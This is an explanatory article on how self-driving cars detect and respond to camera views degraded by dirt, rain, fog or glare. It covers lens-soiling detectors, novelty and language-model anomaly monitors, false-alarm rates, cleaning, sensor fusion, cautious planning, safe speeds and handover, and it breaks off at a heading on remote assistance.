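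People can also decide not to drive. They wait for fog to lift or, as Pretto and colleagues mention, clear a misted windscreen before setting off. Suppose 90 of 100 trips each carry a 1 in 10,000 risk of a crash, and the other ten, in thick fog, each carry a 1 in 100 risk. A driver who cancels those ten has an average risk of 1 in 10,000 per trip, while the average for an equally skilled driver who makes all 100 trips is about 11 times as high. If a test makes a policy drive in every condition, the policy should therefore be compared with people who also had to drive, or else be allowed to decline trips.

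Finally, human drivers and learned policies differ in what they have learned before they start to drive. A new driver has spent many years watching objects disappear behind others and reappear, looking through dirty windows, and moving around in the dark. Kujala and colleagues' results suggest that some of the skill comes from this experience and some from driving. Drivers with less than 50,000 kilometres of experience chose almost the same blind distances on suburban roads as those with more than 200,000 (medians of 7.0 and 6.3 metres), but they didn't keep to their lane as well.

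Comparing a person's hours at the wheel with the hours of driving in a policy's training data leaves out most of what the person has learned. If the policy uses pretrained features, the comparison can also leave out part of what the policy has learned.

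## How can a car tell that its view is blocked or unfamiliar?

A human driver notices when something is on the windshield and reaches for the wipers. A learned driving policy produces an output even when the camera image shows only mud, and nothing signals that the view is blocked. The car therefore needs a separate monitor to check whether the policy's output is reliable.

Researchers have built several kinds of monitors to detect blocked or unfamiliar views. Sensor-health monitors check the lens for dirt, water or ice. Novelty monitors measure how much an image differs from the training data. Semantic monitors use language models to check whether the objects in a scene make sense together. All of them raise false alarms, which can easily outnumber the correct ones because badly degraded views are rare.

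### Detecting dirt on the lens

Degradation detection means judging whether the sensors can still see well enough for the car to drive, and Tesla's cars have this function. Much of the published research on lens dirt comes from the car-parts supplier Valeo. *SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that finds dirt in images from four cameras on the outside of a car. The researchers collected 76,448 images, and people drew polygons around the dirty areas. An area counted as opaque if nobody could tell what was behind it, and as transparent if it looked blurred or distorted but still showed the scene's colours. The labels describe the effect on the view rather than the substance, so water can be labelled opaque.

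The network divides the image into tiles of 64 × 64 pixels and classifies each one. The car can then discount what it detects in the dirty tiles and keep using the others. This may not be enough, because a neural network's output at one point can depend on the whole image. Uřičář and colleagues knew of no research on how dirt in one part of an image affects the rest.

The network detected about 99% or more of the dirty tiles on every camera. Its precision, the share of its detections that were correct, was much lower, from 59% on the front camera to 71% on the right-hand one. At high speed, it often misclassified motion blur as transparent dirt.

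*WoodScape* (Yogamani, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) released 5,000 images with these polygon labels as part of a larger driving dataset. Its small baseline network labels whole images and scored 84.5%. Each image's score is the number of labels shared by the prediction and the correct answer, divided by the number that appear in either. If an image contains both opaque and transparent dirt and the network predicts only opaque dirt, it scores 50%. The 84.5% is therefore not comparable with the tile results.

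Giving each tile a single label can hide a lot of dirt. *TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a tile that scores 47% for clean, 5% for transparent dirt, 13% for semi-transparent and 35% for opaque. A classifier that picks the highest score calls this tile clean, although the three kinds of dirt total 53%.

Their network instead estimates coverage, the fraction of a tile's pixels that belong to each of the four classes. For example, a tile might be 60% clean and 40% opaque. The estimates were typically off by about 10 percentage points. The part of the network that makes them runs about ten times faster than a part that labels every pixel, which matters on a car's small processor.

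Das and colleagues also tested a network that classified 16 tiles in each image. It classified 9.0% of 124,807 clean tiles as dirty, and only 0.8% of 62,491 dirty tiles as clean. It was much worse at distinguishing kinds of dirt, and labelled only 58% of transparent tiles correctly. The people who labelled the images were also inconsistent in distinguishing transparent from semi-transparent.

These results may be too optimistic. The images were frames taken half a second apart from short videos, so the same dirt in the same scene could appear in both the training and test images. Das and colleagues suspect that the network partly memorised scenes, because adding altered copies of the training images lowered its scores.

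The network often mistook clouds and sun glare for opaque dirt. Mistaking glare for dirt is a problem if the car responds by washing the lens, since washing won't remove the glare. But glare does hide part of the road, so the same output would be a useful warning to a driving policy.

### Triggering the lens washer

In a supervised car, a dirt detector can just warn the driver that the cameras have become less reliable, but a driverless car also has to remove the dirt. In the system that Uřičář and colleagues describe, a nozzle sprays warm water on the lens, which also removes ice. Some versions then blow the lens dry. Each false alarm wastes water from a small tank that needs regular refilling.

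According to Das and colleagues, earlier detectors started the washer when most of the tiles were not labeled clean. Mud on 8 of 16 tiles would therefore not start the washer, even if the mud hid the road and the clean half showed only sky. Coverage estimates would allow a better rule, such as washing the lens whenever opaque dirt covers more than a fifth of the tiles that normally show the road.

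### Making artificial dirt

Dirty images are hard to collect. *Let's Get Dirty* describes how Valeo's drivers put a random pattern of dirt on a lens, drove for a while, and then repeated the process. Covering cities, country roads and motorways in this way takes a long time. The paper therefore proposes generating the dirt by computer:

1. One network learns to turn clean images into dirty ones, and another learns the reverse. Training requires that a round trip through both returns roughly the original image, so no matching pairs of clean and dirty photographs are necessary.
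2. A further network marks the dirt in the generated image. A filter softens the edges of this mask, because real dirt close to a lens has blurred edges.
3. The software pastes the dirt onto the clean image.

The last step uses an equation of the same form as the fog model:

$$\hat{I} = (1-m)\,I + m\,I_s$$

Here $I$ is the clean image, $I_s$ is the generated dirty image, and $m$ is the mask, which runs from 0 (no dirt) to 1 (opaque). The mask also serves as the label, so nobody has to draw polygons around the dirt.

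This method gives no control over where the dirt appears and works poorly for water. A second method, DirtyGAN, creates a new dirt shape by blending two real ones, then changes only the pixels inside that shape.

Adding generated images of dirt to the training data greatly improved a dirt detector tested on 2,000 real images. Training on 8,000 real images gave a score of 73.95%, and adding 8,000 generated ones raised it to 91.71%. Adding ordinary variations of the real images instead, such as mirrored copies, raised it only to 78.20%. Training on generated images alone gave 47.41%, so the detector still needed real ones. The gain also depends on the task. In an earlier test by Uřičář and colleagues, generated images raised the detection rate for whole images only from 55% to 58%.

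### Using the fact that dirt stays put

Mud on a lens stays in the same place in the image while the world moves past. Over five frames, a patch of road might have a brightness of 92, 118, 75, 130 and 101, while a patch of dried mud stays at 41 or 42. *Let's Get Dirty* mentions that detectors could use this difference, but the detectors in all four Valeo papers don't, because they classify one image at a time.

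A detector that identified mud by its lack of motion in the image would have other problems. Nothing in the image moves when the car is parked, and the car's own bumper never moves. On a straight road, clouds and the sun also stay almost still because they are so far away. A bend would help to separate them from mud, because they move across the image as the car turns while the mud stays in place. At 15 m/s on a bend with a radius of 500 metres, the car turns by 1.7 degrees a second.

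Water is harder to recognise in this way because drops run down the lens and new ones arrive. Comparing frames also takes time. If a detector needs one second of images, a car moving at 15 m/s travels 15 metres after the splash before the detector produces a result.

### Measuring how unfamiliar an image is

A dirt detector can find only the kinds of problem labeled in its training data. A novelty monitor learns what ordinary driving looks like and flags whatever differs from it, so it needs no examples of failure.

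Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a monitor called SelfOracle around an autoencoder. This is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild the image from it. After training on ordinary driving, it should rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the average squared difference between the original image $x$ and the rebuilt image $x'$:

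$$d(x,x') = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}\big(x_{ijc}-x'_{ijc}\big)^2$$

$W$ and $H$ are the width and height in pixels, and $C$ is the number of colour channels.

SelfOracle sets its threshold by fitting a gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve for positive numbers, to the scores from ordinary driving. The designer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate $\varepsilon$, and the threshold is the score that ordinary images exceed at that rate. In the paper's example, the fitted curve has a mean of about 0.038. An $\varepsilon$ of 5% gives a threshold of about 0.056, and 1% gives about 0.065. SelfOracle compares the average score over recent frames with this threshold, so a single odd frame doesn't set off the alarm.

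They tested it in a simulator with three steering networks on three tracks. The 72 simulations included normal conditions as well as darkness, rain, snow and fog, separately and in combination. The monitor had to raise an alarm during a window of about three seconds, which ended at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The table gives the main results as percentages.

| Monitor | Chosen $\varepsilon$ | Failures predicted | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, altered conditions | Alarms that were correct |
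|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 5 | 77.0 | 4.6 | 11.9 | 28.3 |
| Variational autoencoder | 1 | 55.9 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 32.2 |
| Simple autoencoder | 5 | 72.4 | 5.2 | 10.6 | 29.8 |
| Network predicting the next frame | 5 | 9.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 31.5 |
| Feature distance (DeepRoad) | 5 | 32.7 | 5.4 | 9.7 | 12.1 |

The paper's introduction gives a detection rate of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, but in the detailed results, the false-alarm rate at 77% detection is 4.6%. An hour contains 1,200 three-second windows, so a 4.6% rate would mean about 55 false alarms an hour in normal conditions. At the stricter setting, there would be two or three false alarms an hour, but the monitor would miss 44% of the failures.

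SelfOracle could often warn up to six seconds ahead. Stocco and colleagues caution that this may be partly because rain, fog and darkness built up gradually in their simulations. A splash covers the lens at once, so it would give no such early signs.

DeepRoad describes each image by features from a network pretrained to recognise everyday objects. Images with similar content should get similar features, so the distance from the training images' features is a measure of novelty. Stocco and colleagues wrote their own version because the original code was not available. Their version reduced each image's features to three numbers and averaged the distances to the nearest 500 of 3,000 training images.

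This version predicted fewer than half as many failures as SelfOracle's best autoencoders. But three numbers can't describe much of a street scene, so the result is weak evidence about how well feature distances work in general.

Neither monitor uses information from inside the driving network. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) identifies this as the main criticism of SelfOracle, which is connected to the driving network only through the images both were trained on. The paper describes an alternative, ThirdEye, which calculates its score from the driving network's internal information. Another option is to run several policies and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

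### Novel but harmless, familiar but dangerous

An unfamiliar image doesn't always lead to bad driving. A newly painted building or an unusual lorry in the next lane may look like nothing in the training data, yet the policy can still drive past it well. When the simulated weather or light changed, SelfOracle's false alarm rate rose from 4.6% to 11.9% at the looser setting. The conditions in those windows were new, but no failure followed.

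The opposite error, missing a real hazard, is more serious. SelfOracle's score is an average over the whole image, so a small but important object barely changes it. For example, a child on the road might cover 100 pixels of a 66 × 200 image with pixel values from 0 to 1. If the autoencoder gets each of those pixels wrong by 0.5, the score rises by only 100 × 0.5² / 13,200, or about 0.002. An ordinary score of 0.038 would become 0.040, still well below the threshold of 0.056.

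A scene can also be dangerous even when every part of it looks familiar. The *Fail2Drive* benchmark, for example, includes a wall with a road printed on it. A monitor that compares camera images with ordinary road images might not flag it.

### Checking whether a scene makes sense

A policy that has learned to stop at stop signs might brake in the middle of the road for a picture of one on a billboard. Researchers call such an unusual combination of familiar things a semantic anomaly. Recognising one requires some of the knowledge that people bring to a scene, such as the fact that a picture of a sign doesn't control traffic.

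*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a monitor that takes a list of the objects in view and prompts a language model to reason step by step about whether any of them could confuse the policy. The driving test cases included the billboard and a lorry carrying switched-off traffic lights. The paper reports that the language model's judgements generally agreed with human reasoning.

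Step-by-step reasoning can take many seconds, which is too slow for a moving car. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system that therefore splits the work between a fast stage and a slow one.

The fast stage only checks whether the robot has met anything similar before. A small language model turns a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with stored embeddings from ordinary operation. In the simplest version, the score is

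$$s = -\max_i \frac{e_i^{\top} e}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert},$$

where $e$ is the new embedding and $e_i$ are the stored ones. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. This is another feature distance, but the features represent the meaning of a description instead of the appearance of an image.

To set the threshold, they calculated this score for every stored embedding against all the others and took the value that 95% of the scores did not exceed. Suppose this value is −0.80. If the description "a traffic light on a lorry" has a similarity of 0.70 to its closest match in the store, its score is −0.70, which is above the threshold, so the system treats the scene as an anomaly.

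In the slow stage, a larger language model then assesses whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, selects one of several fallback plans. Until the model finishes, the robot keeps all of those plans possible, usually by slowing down.

Sinha and colleagues tested the stages separately on written descriptions of what a robot might see. In the hardest set, for a flying taxi, a fast stage using MPNet, a small model with about 110 million parameters, correctly told ordinary scenes from anomalous ones 93% of the time. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time when it answered directly and 86% when it reasoned first. The small model had the advantage of comparing each scene with stored examples of ordinary operation.

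The stored examples need to cover a wide range of things. A flock of birds counted as an anomaly but could look similar to a single bird, which counted as ordinary. Accuracy depended more on the variety of stored observations than on their number.

The slow stage determined whether an anomaly required a fallback plan. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning recognised 89% of the dangerous anomalies and wrongly reacted to 10% of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5, answering directly, recognised 97% but also reacted to 54% of the harmless ones.

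The stages differ in speed. Finding the objects and calculating the MPNet embedding took about 0.05 seconds on a small on-board computer, during which a car at 15 m/s travels less than a metre. GPT-4's step-by-step answer, which came over the internet, took 19 seconds on average, during which the same car would travel about 280 metres. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to the accuracy or speed of newer ones.

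In 500 simulated flights, drones using AESOP always reached the landing area that the language model had chosen. A planner that kept fallback plans ready but ignored the time spent waiting for the model's answer succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that began planning only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15%. These rates measure whether the drone could still reach the chosen area, not whether the choice was good. The simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds, but GPT-3.5 with step-by-step reasoning took 3.1 seconds on average in the hardware tests.

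*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested several newer language models on real driving situations already classified as anomalies. It suggests using the models to complement other systems, but its findings are mainly qualitative. Because it tested the models only on anomalies, it also can't show how often they would raise false alarms on ordinary streets.

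A semantic monitor of this kind is poor at recognising a view blocked by mud, because it works from a description of the scene. If mud hides a stopped lorry, the object detector may detect nothing, and the language model then receives a description of an empty road. A dirt detector would need to add to that description that half of the view is missing.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a car's view is badly degraded in one minute of every 1,000. A monitor catches 99% of those minutes and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

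$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.09.$$

In a million minutes of driving, the view is degraded in 1,000, and the monitor catches 990 of them. It also wrongly flags 9,990 of the other 999,000 minutes. Only 990 of its 10,980 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

Published test results can hide this problem, because test sets contain far more dirt than ordinary driving does. In the test images of Uřičář and colleagues, 52% had some dirt on the lens. About a third of the tiles in the tests by Das and colleagues were dirty, and about 85% of the tiles that their network called dirty really were. If only one tile in 1,000 were dirty, the same error rates would make it right about 1% of the time. (A washer that responds only to many dirty tiles at once would ignore some of these errors.)

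Designers therefore have a strong reason to raise the threshold. In the example, the monitor raises 9,990 false alarms for every 10 degraded minutes it misses. A driver who keeps getting false warnings may start to ignore them or switch the system off, and a driverless car that keeps stopping for no reason annoys its passengers and blocks traffic. Most of the missed minutes pass without a crash, so nobody notices them.

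SelfOracle's results show roughly how a higher threshold makes alarms more reliable but misses more failures. If a failure were approaching in one window of every 1,000 and the rest were normal, about 2% of alarms would be correct at the lower threshold and about 22% at the higher one. The share of failures missed would rise from 23% to 44%.

Whether a 9% chance of being right is good enough depends on how the car responds to the alarm. With about ten false alarms for every correct one, a response is worthwhile if it prevents more than ten times as much harm in a degraded minute as it causes in a good one. Slowing down slightly could easily meet this test, while stopping in a motorway lane might not. A car could therefore use a low threshold for mild responses and a higher one for drastic ones. Similarly, a fast alarm in AESOP only makes the robot keep its possible responses available until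 the slow stage has checked the alarm.

Combining monitors can also help. If two monitors each had the error rates in the example and made mistakes independently, alarms raised by both would be correct about 91% of the time and would still catch 98% of the degraded minutes. In practice, their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A bright bank of cloud could falsely trigger both a monitor that detects dirt and one that detects unfamiliar images.

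The car can also take the conditions into account. On a slushy road behind a lorry, the view might be degraded in one minute of every ten, and 92% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. A car could lower its threshold for responding to an alarm in such conditions and raise it on dry, sunny days, but the higher threshold would delay its response when water from a puddle covered the lens on a clear afternoon.

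## What can a car do once it knows it cannot trust its view?

A warning about a dirty camera is useful only if the car can respond to it. The car might clean the lens or repair the image, rely on its other sensors, drive more cautiously, ask a person for help, or stop. The right choice depends on what is wrong. For example, washing the lens removes mud but doesn't help with fog or low sun.

### Cleaning the lens

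Robotaxi companies build cleaning equipment into their sensors. Waymo's *A fog blog* (2021) lists water-repellent films, bodywork that guides air around the sensors, a device that puffs air, and a wiper. Waymo's *Creating an all weather driver* (2025) adds heating elements, with the stated aim of letting the car keep driving without pulling over. WardsAuto's *I can see clearly now* describes a Ford system that funnels air through slots to form a curtain in front of the lens. Engineers tested it with a launcher they built to shoot insects at the sensors. A few still got through, so Ford added a liquid washer.

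*A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal, 2026) tested an air curtain that cost less than 100 euros and blew air across a camera on a research car. The researchers recorded 100 seconds of video in each condition, with a pedestrian in view. A small neural network detected the pedestrian in 100% of frames in dry weather, 8.3% in rain without the air curtain, and 41.6% in rain with it.

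With the air curtain, the network detected the pedestrian five times as often but still missed them in more than half the frames. This was one small test with one camera, and some of the remaining misses may have come from rain in the air, which a lens cleaner cannot remove.

### Repairing the image

Software can also try to repair a damaged image before it reaches the driving policy. *Generalizable Image Repair for Robust Visual Autonomous Racing* (Sobolewski, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulator for small self-driving race cars. The best repair network was a CycleGAN, which works like Valeo's first dirt generator but removes damage instead of adding it.

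A repaired image can look good to a person and still make the car steer badly. The training therefore also penalised the difference

$$\lVert h(y) - h(r(\hat{y})) \rVert,$$

where $h$ is the driving network, $y$ is a clean image, $\hat{y}$ is the damaged version and $r$ is the repair network. If the driving network steers 0.30 on the clean image and 0.22 on the repaired one, the steering part of the penalty is 0.08, however realistic the repair looks. This penalty requires matching pairs of clean and damaged images.

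The table gives the car's typical distance from the centre of the track (the root mean square), in metres.

| Image | No repair | With repair | Used to train the repair network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.55 | 1.24 | yes |
| Darkened | 3.06 | 1.35 | yes |
| Random black and white pixels | 1.57 | 1.35 | yes |
| Rain | 2.26 | 1.39 | yes |
| Fog | 1.14 | 1.09 | no |
| Snow | 2.12 | 1.83 | no |
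| All six | 2.05 | 1.39 | |

Most of the improvement came in darkness and rain, which the repair network had trained on. The gains were much smaller in fog and snow, which it had not trained on. The unrepaired car drove closer to the centre in fog than with normal images, so differences of a few tenths of a metre may be noise.

Training the driving network on the same three kinds of damage gave an overall error of 1.81 metres, so repair did better here. But the result depended heavily on how the CycleGAN was trained. One version, trained with a different driving network and a different set of damage, raised the error to 2.34 metres, which was worse than no repair.

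Sobolewski and colleagues didn't test mud or glare. Opaque mud would be much harder to handle, because a repair network could only guess what was behind it. If the network has learned to produce images that look like ordinary driving, it may fill the muddy patch with empty road, even if a lorry is there. A novelty monitor that checked the repaired image would then find nothing unusual, so it should check the original image.

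The system also repairs every image, including clean ones, which can add errors and delay. Sobolewski and colleagues plan to add a detector that switches the repair on only when an image is damaged.

### Using other sensors

A second sensor can supply information that a dirty camera has lost. *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (Kumar, Truong and colleagues, 2025) measures how much clean radar and lidar data help SimpleBEV, the overhead-map model, when simulated dirt blurs the camera images. The scores, out of 100, again measure overlap with the vehicles' true positions.

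| Sensors | Clean cameras | Dirty cameras | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 47.4 | 34.3 | 27.6% |
| Cameras and radar | 55.7 | 43.1 | 22.6% |
| Cameras and lidar | 60.8 | 50.3 | 17.2% |
| All three | 64.5 | 54.5 | 15.5% |

With lidar, the model scored higher with dirty cameras (50.3) than with clean cameras alone (47.4). Radar didn't quite make up for the dirt. It added 8.8 points when the cameras were dirty and 8.3 when they were clean, so most of its benefit had little to do with dirt. The test covers only perception, so it doesn't show whether a car would drive better.

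Thermal cameras, which detect heat, may also help. *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) finds that raindrops badly affect colour cameras but hardly affect thermal ones. Even with a drop about 6 millimetres wide on the glass, the thermal camera kept 90% of its normal response.

### Are cameras enough?

Tesla stopped using radar in 2021 and switched it off in older cars that had it, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, argued that "humans drive with eyes & biological neural nets", so cameras and artificial networks should be able to do the same. He also said Tesla's cameras had become so good that radar added more noise than information. If the radar detects an object where the cameras show an open road, the software has to act on one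 or the other, and the wrong choice could cause needless braking or a crash.

Waymo (2026) argues for keeping several kinds of sensor. In a post on its sixth-generation system, it says that lidar and radar let the car keep perceiving its surroundings when a camera's view is limited, and that radar gives the car more time to identify objects in severe weather. Both companies are defending products they sell, so their claims need independent support.

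People can drive by sight, but that doesn't show that today's cameras and networks are good enough to do the same. Drivers have some advantages over an outside camera, because they sit well back from the glass, have wipers, and can move their heads or lower a sun visor. People also crash in fog, so matching them may be too low a standard for a car that could carry radar.

In Lambertenghi and colleagues' street tests, a single camera with suitable training was enough for driving in real mud and glare. Their lidar-based system collided in simulated fog, so a different sensor doesn't guarantee safe driving. But a radar might detect an object that a completely opaque patch of mud hides from the camera, which the camera can't do however it is trained.

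The value of a second sensor depends largely on whether it fails at the same time as the first. Suppose the cameras and the radar are each unusable for one minute in 1,000. If they fail independently, both are unusable for one minute in a million. If slush covers the radar during a tenth of the minutes when it covers the cameras, both are unusable for one minute in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Radar would therefore most benefit cars that often drive in fog and glare, which barely affect it, rather than in heavy slush.

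### Planning cautiously

When neither cleaning nor another sensor restores the view, the car can still choose a path that is less likely to be badly wrong. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) proposed robust imitative planning, which uses an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task separately. Each network starts from different random values and trains on a different random sample of the expert's drives.

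Given an observation $x$ and a possible path $y$, network $k$ estimates how likely the expert would be to take that path, $q_k(y \mid x)$. In familiar scenes, the networks have learned from similar examples and should give similar estimates. In unfamiliar ones, the training data don't force them to agree. The method measures their disagreement by the variance

$$u(y) = \operatorname{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y \mid x)\big].$$

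A high $u(y)$ is a warning that the scene may be outside the training data. To choose a path anyway, Filos and colleagues tested two rules:

$$y_{\text{worst}} = \arg\max_y \min_k \log q_k(y \mid x), \qquad y_{\text{average}} = \arg\max_y \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log q_k(y \mid x).$$

The worst-case rule scores each path by the lowest estimate that any of the $K$ networks gives it, then picks the path with the highest score. The average rule uses the mean of the estimates instead. In both cases, the full method also rewards paths that end near the destination.

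Suppose that a car approaches its first roundabout, where traffic circulates anticlockwise, and three networks give these invented log-likelihoods:

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest | $u(y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the island | −1 | −9 | −8 | −6.0 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Left, against the traffic | −8 | −1.5 | −2 | −3.8 | −8 | 8.7 |
| Right, with the traffic | −4 | −4 | −5 | −4.3 | −5 | 0.2 |

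A planner that used only network 1 would drive over the island. One that used the average rule would turn left, because two of the networks give that path a high likelihood. One that used the worst-case rule would turn right, because that is the only path that no network rates as very unlikely.

### Results on unfamiliar roads

To test the method, Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator. The policies learned from demonstrations in one simulated town, then had to drive through unusual turns, hills and roundabouts that did not appear in training. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination without breaking a traffic rule or having an accident. The table gives success rates in percent.

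| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74.3 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| Ensemble, most optimistic estimate | 68.6 | 75.0 | 6.0 |
| Ensemble, average rule | 84.3 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| Ensemble, worst-case rule | 87.1 | 87.5 | 42.0 |

Both cautious rules beat the single network on every kind of road. An ensemble alone wasn't enough, because a planner that followed its most optimistic network did worst of the four at roundabouts. The worst-case rule succeeded in 21 of 50 roundabout runs, compared with 10 for the single network. It still failed 58% of the time because a cautious rule doesn't add the skills a policy lacks for driving through a roundabout.

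The ensemble's variance also helped to predict crashes, but the single network's own likelihood estimate didn't. Filos and colleagues tested this by collecting 50 scenes that led to crashes for each method and looking at the uncertainty four seconds before each crash.

In a variant called AdaRIP, an expert supplies a path when $u(y)$ exceeds a threshold. The car follows the path, and the networks learn from the new example. This resembles DAgger, but AdaRIP uses the expert only when the networks disagree. On the hardest CARNOVEL tasks, its success rate rose as it collected more demonstrations. But the expert in these tests was CARLA's autopilot, which, unlike a person, doesn't need time to look up and understand the scene. The networks can also forget earlier skills as they learn new ones.

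Disagreement is an imperfect warning because networks trained on similar data can make the same mistake. For example, they might all learn the brake-light shortcut, and $u(y)$ would then stay low as the car approached a pedestrian. Another limitation is that CARNOVEL tested new road shapes rather than dirty sensors.

### From cautious planning to recovery

Systems developed since the 2020 results do more than choose the safest-looking path. In *Fare*, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) built a method that also finds which part of the image is causing trouble and moves the robot away from it. They tested it on a four-legged walking robot, not a car.

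Fare needs only one network, which avoids the cost of running an ensemble. It works as follows:

1. The network compresses each image into a short code and uses the code to choose an action. Training keeps the codes for ordinary images close to a standard bell curve.
2. An unfamiliar image tends to produce a code far from that curve. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the robot treats the image as out-of-distribution (OOD).
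3. The software traces which part of the image contributed most to the distance.
4. If that part is on the left, the robot turns right, and vice versa. Otherwise, it retraces its recent steps.
5. If several attempts fail, it stops and asks for help.

Wang and colleagues ran ten trials of each kind of failure. When they blacked out the camera, the robot detected the problem and asked for help every time. This took 5 seconds with one navigation policy and 10 with another. When someone suddenly stepped close to the robot, the version with the faster response detected the problem in nine trials and recovered in eight. A version that chose its recovery moves at random recovered in five.

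A car would have trouble copying some of these moves. It can't safely reverse along a busy road, and in 5 seconds at 15 m/s it would travel 75 metres. A completely black image is one of the easiest faults to detect, so the perfect score doesn't show how Fare would handle a lens half covered in mud.

*AutoAgent0*, from October 2026, applies the idea of recovery to simulated cars. Separate detectors check what is on the road, and fixed rules reject any planned path that looks unsafe. If the rules reject every path, a vision-language model chooses a manoeuvre such as waiting, creeping forward, reversing or steering around an obstacle. The rules check this manoeuvre too. If they reject it, the model receives the reason and tries again.

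The researchers added these parts one at a time to SparseDriveV2, a camera-based driving policy, and tested it on the Fail2Drive benchmark of familiar and unfamiliar situations.

| System | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Plus rules that reject unsafe paths | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| Plus better detection of objects | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Plus recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |

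Rejecting unsafe paths prevented most collisions but slightly lowered the success rate, because the car often had no better option than braking. Recovery manoeuvres helped more cars reach their destinations but also led to some extra collisions.

A simpler method did worse. It slowed the car whenever the policy's own scores looked uncertain, which lowered the success rate from 63.8% to 46.3% on a subset of the routes. The benchmark counts waiting too long as a failure, but on a real road waiting might sometimes be the right decision.

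The gain from 63.4% to 83.4% also overstates what the recovery system contributes. Its detectors use lidar, which SparseDriveV2 lacks, and the main detector comes from another driving model, BridgeDrive. Adding AutoAgent0 to BridgeDrive gives a fairer estimate of the benefit, which is still substantial. The success rate rose from 85.0% to 90.3% overall, and from 75.0% to 85.3% on the unfamiliar routes.

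The vision-language model took about 4.7 seconds on average to respond, and a car at 15 m/s would travel about 70 metres in that time. So it can help a car that has already stopped or slowed down, but a faster system has to do the initial braking. Fail2Drive doesn't include dirty lenses, so the recovery system hasn't been tested with one.

### Slowing down

A car that can see only a short distance should drive slowly enough to stop within it. At speed $v$, it travels $v\tau$ during a delay of $\tau$ seconds and then $v^2/2a$ while braking at a rate $a$. To stop within a clear distance $d$, it needs

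$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v \le a\left(-\tau + \sqrt{\tau^2 + \frac{2d}{a}}\right).$$

With 40 metres of clear view, a one-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², the limit is $5(-1+\sqrt{17})$, or about 15.6 m/s (56 km/h). At that speed, the car covers about 15.6 metres before it starts to brake and 24.4 metres while braking. The table gives the limit for other cases, in metres per second.

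| Clear view | 1 s delay, braking at 5 m/s² | 2 s delay, braking at 5 m/s² | 1 s delay, braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 6.2 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| 20 m | 10.0 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| 40 m | 15.6 | 12.4 | 12.8 |
| 80 m | 23.7 | 20.0 | 19.1 |

An extra second of delay lowers the limit at 40 metres by about as much as a slippery road does. The time a monitor takes to recognise fog or dirt is part of the delay, so a slow monitor lowers the limit even if it is accurate.

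The formula assumes that anything in the way is standing still. If another vehicle might be approaching in the same lane, at the same speed and braking equally hard, each has only half the distance to stop in. With 40 metres of clear view, the limit then falls to 10 m/s.

In fog, the clear distance moves forward with the car, so it can continue at a safe speed. When an opaque splash blocks the view, the clear distance shrinks as the car moves because it sees no new road. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s saw 40 metres of empty road just before the splash. It needs 37.5 metres to stop, including a one-second delay before braking, so it can wait less than a fifth of a second beyond that delay. If it waits another full second to see whether the wiper clears the glass, it can no longer be sure of stopping within the stretch it saw. Even if it starts to stop immediately, someone may have stepped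 into that stretch since the splash.

### Handing over to the driver

In a supervised car, the driver may be able to see when the camera can't. The car can sound an alert for the driver to take over, but it has to keep driving safely until then.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long 26 people took to resume control of an automated car in a driving simulator at 70 mph (31 m/s). The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and generally longer if they had been reading. At that speed, a car covers about 60 metres in 2 seconds and 800 metres in 26.

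These requests weren't urgent, so the longest times probably don't show how people would respond in an emergency. But drivers who react faster may steer before they understand the scene. A person who has been watching the road, as supervised systems require, should need less time than someone who has been reading.

A handover therefore works best when the view gets worse gradually. If fog is thickening, the car can slow down and alert the driver while it can still see far enough to drive. After a sudden splash, it should brake at once without waiting for the driver. An alert just before impact is too late to help, and US regulators are investigating crashes in which Tesla's alerts came that late.

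### Asking for remote assistance

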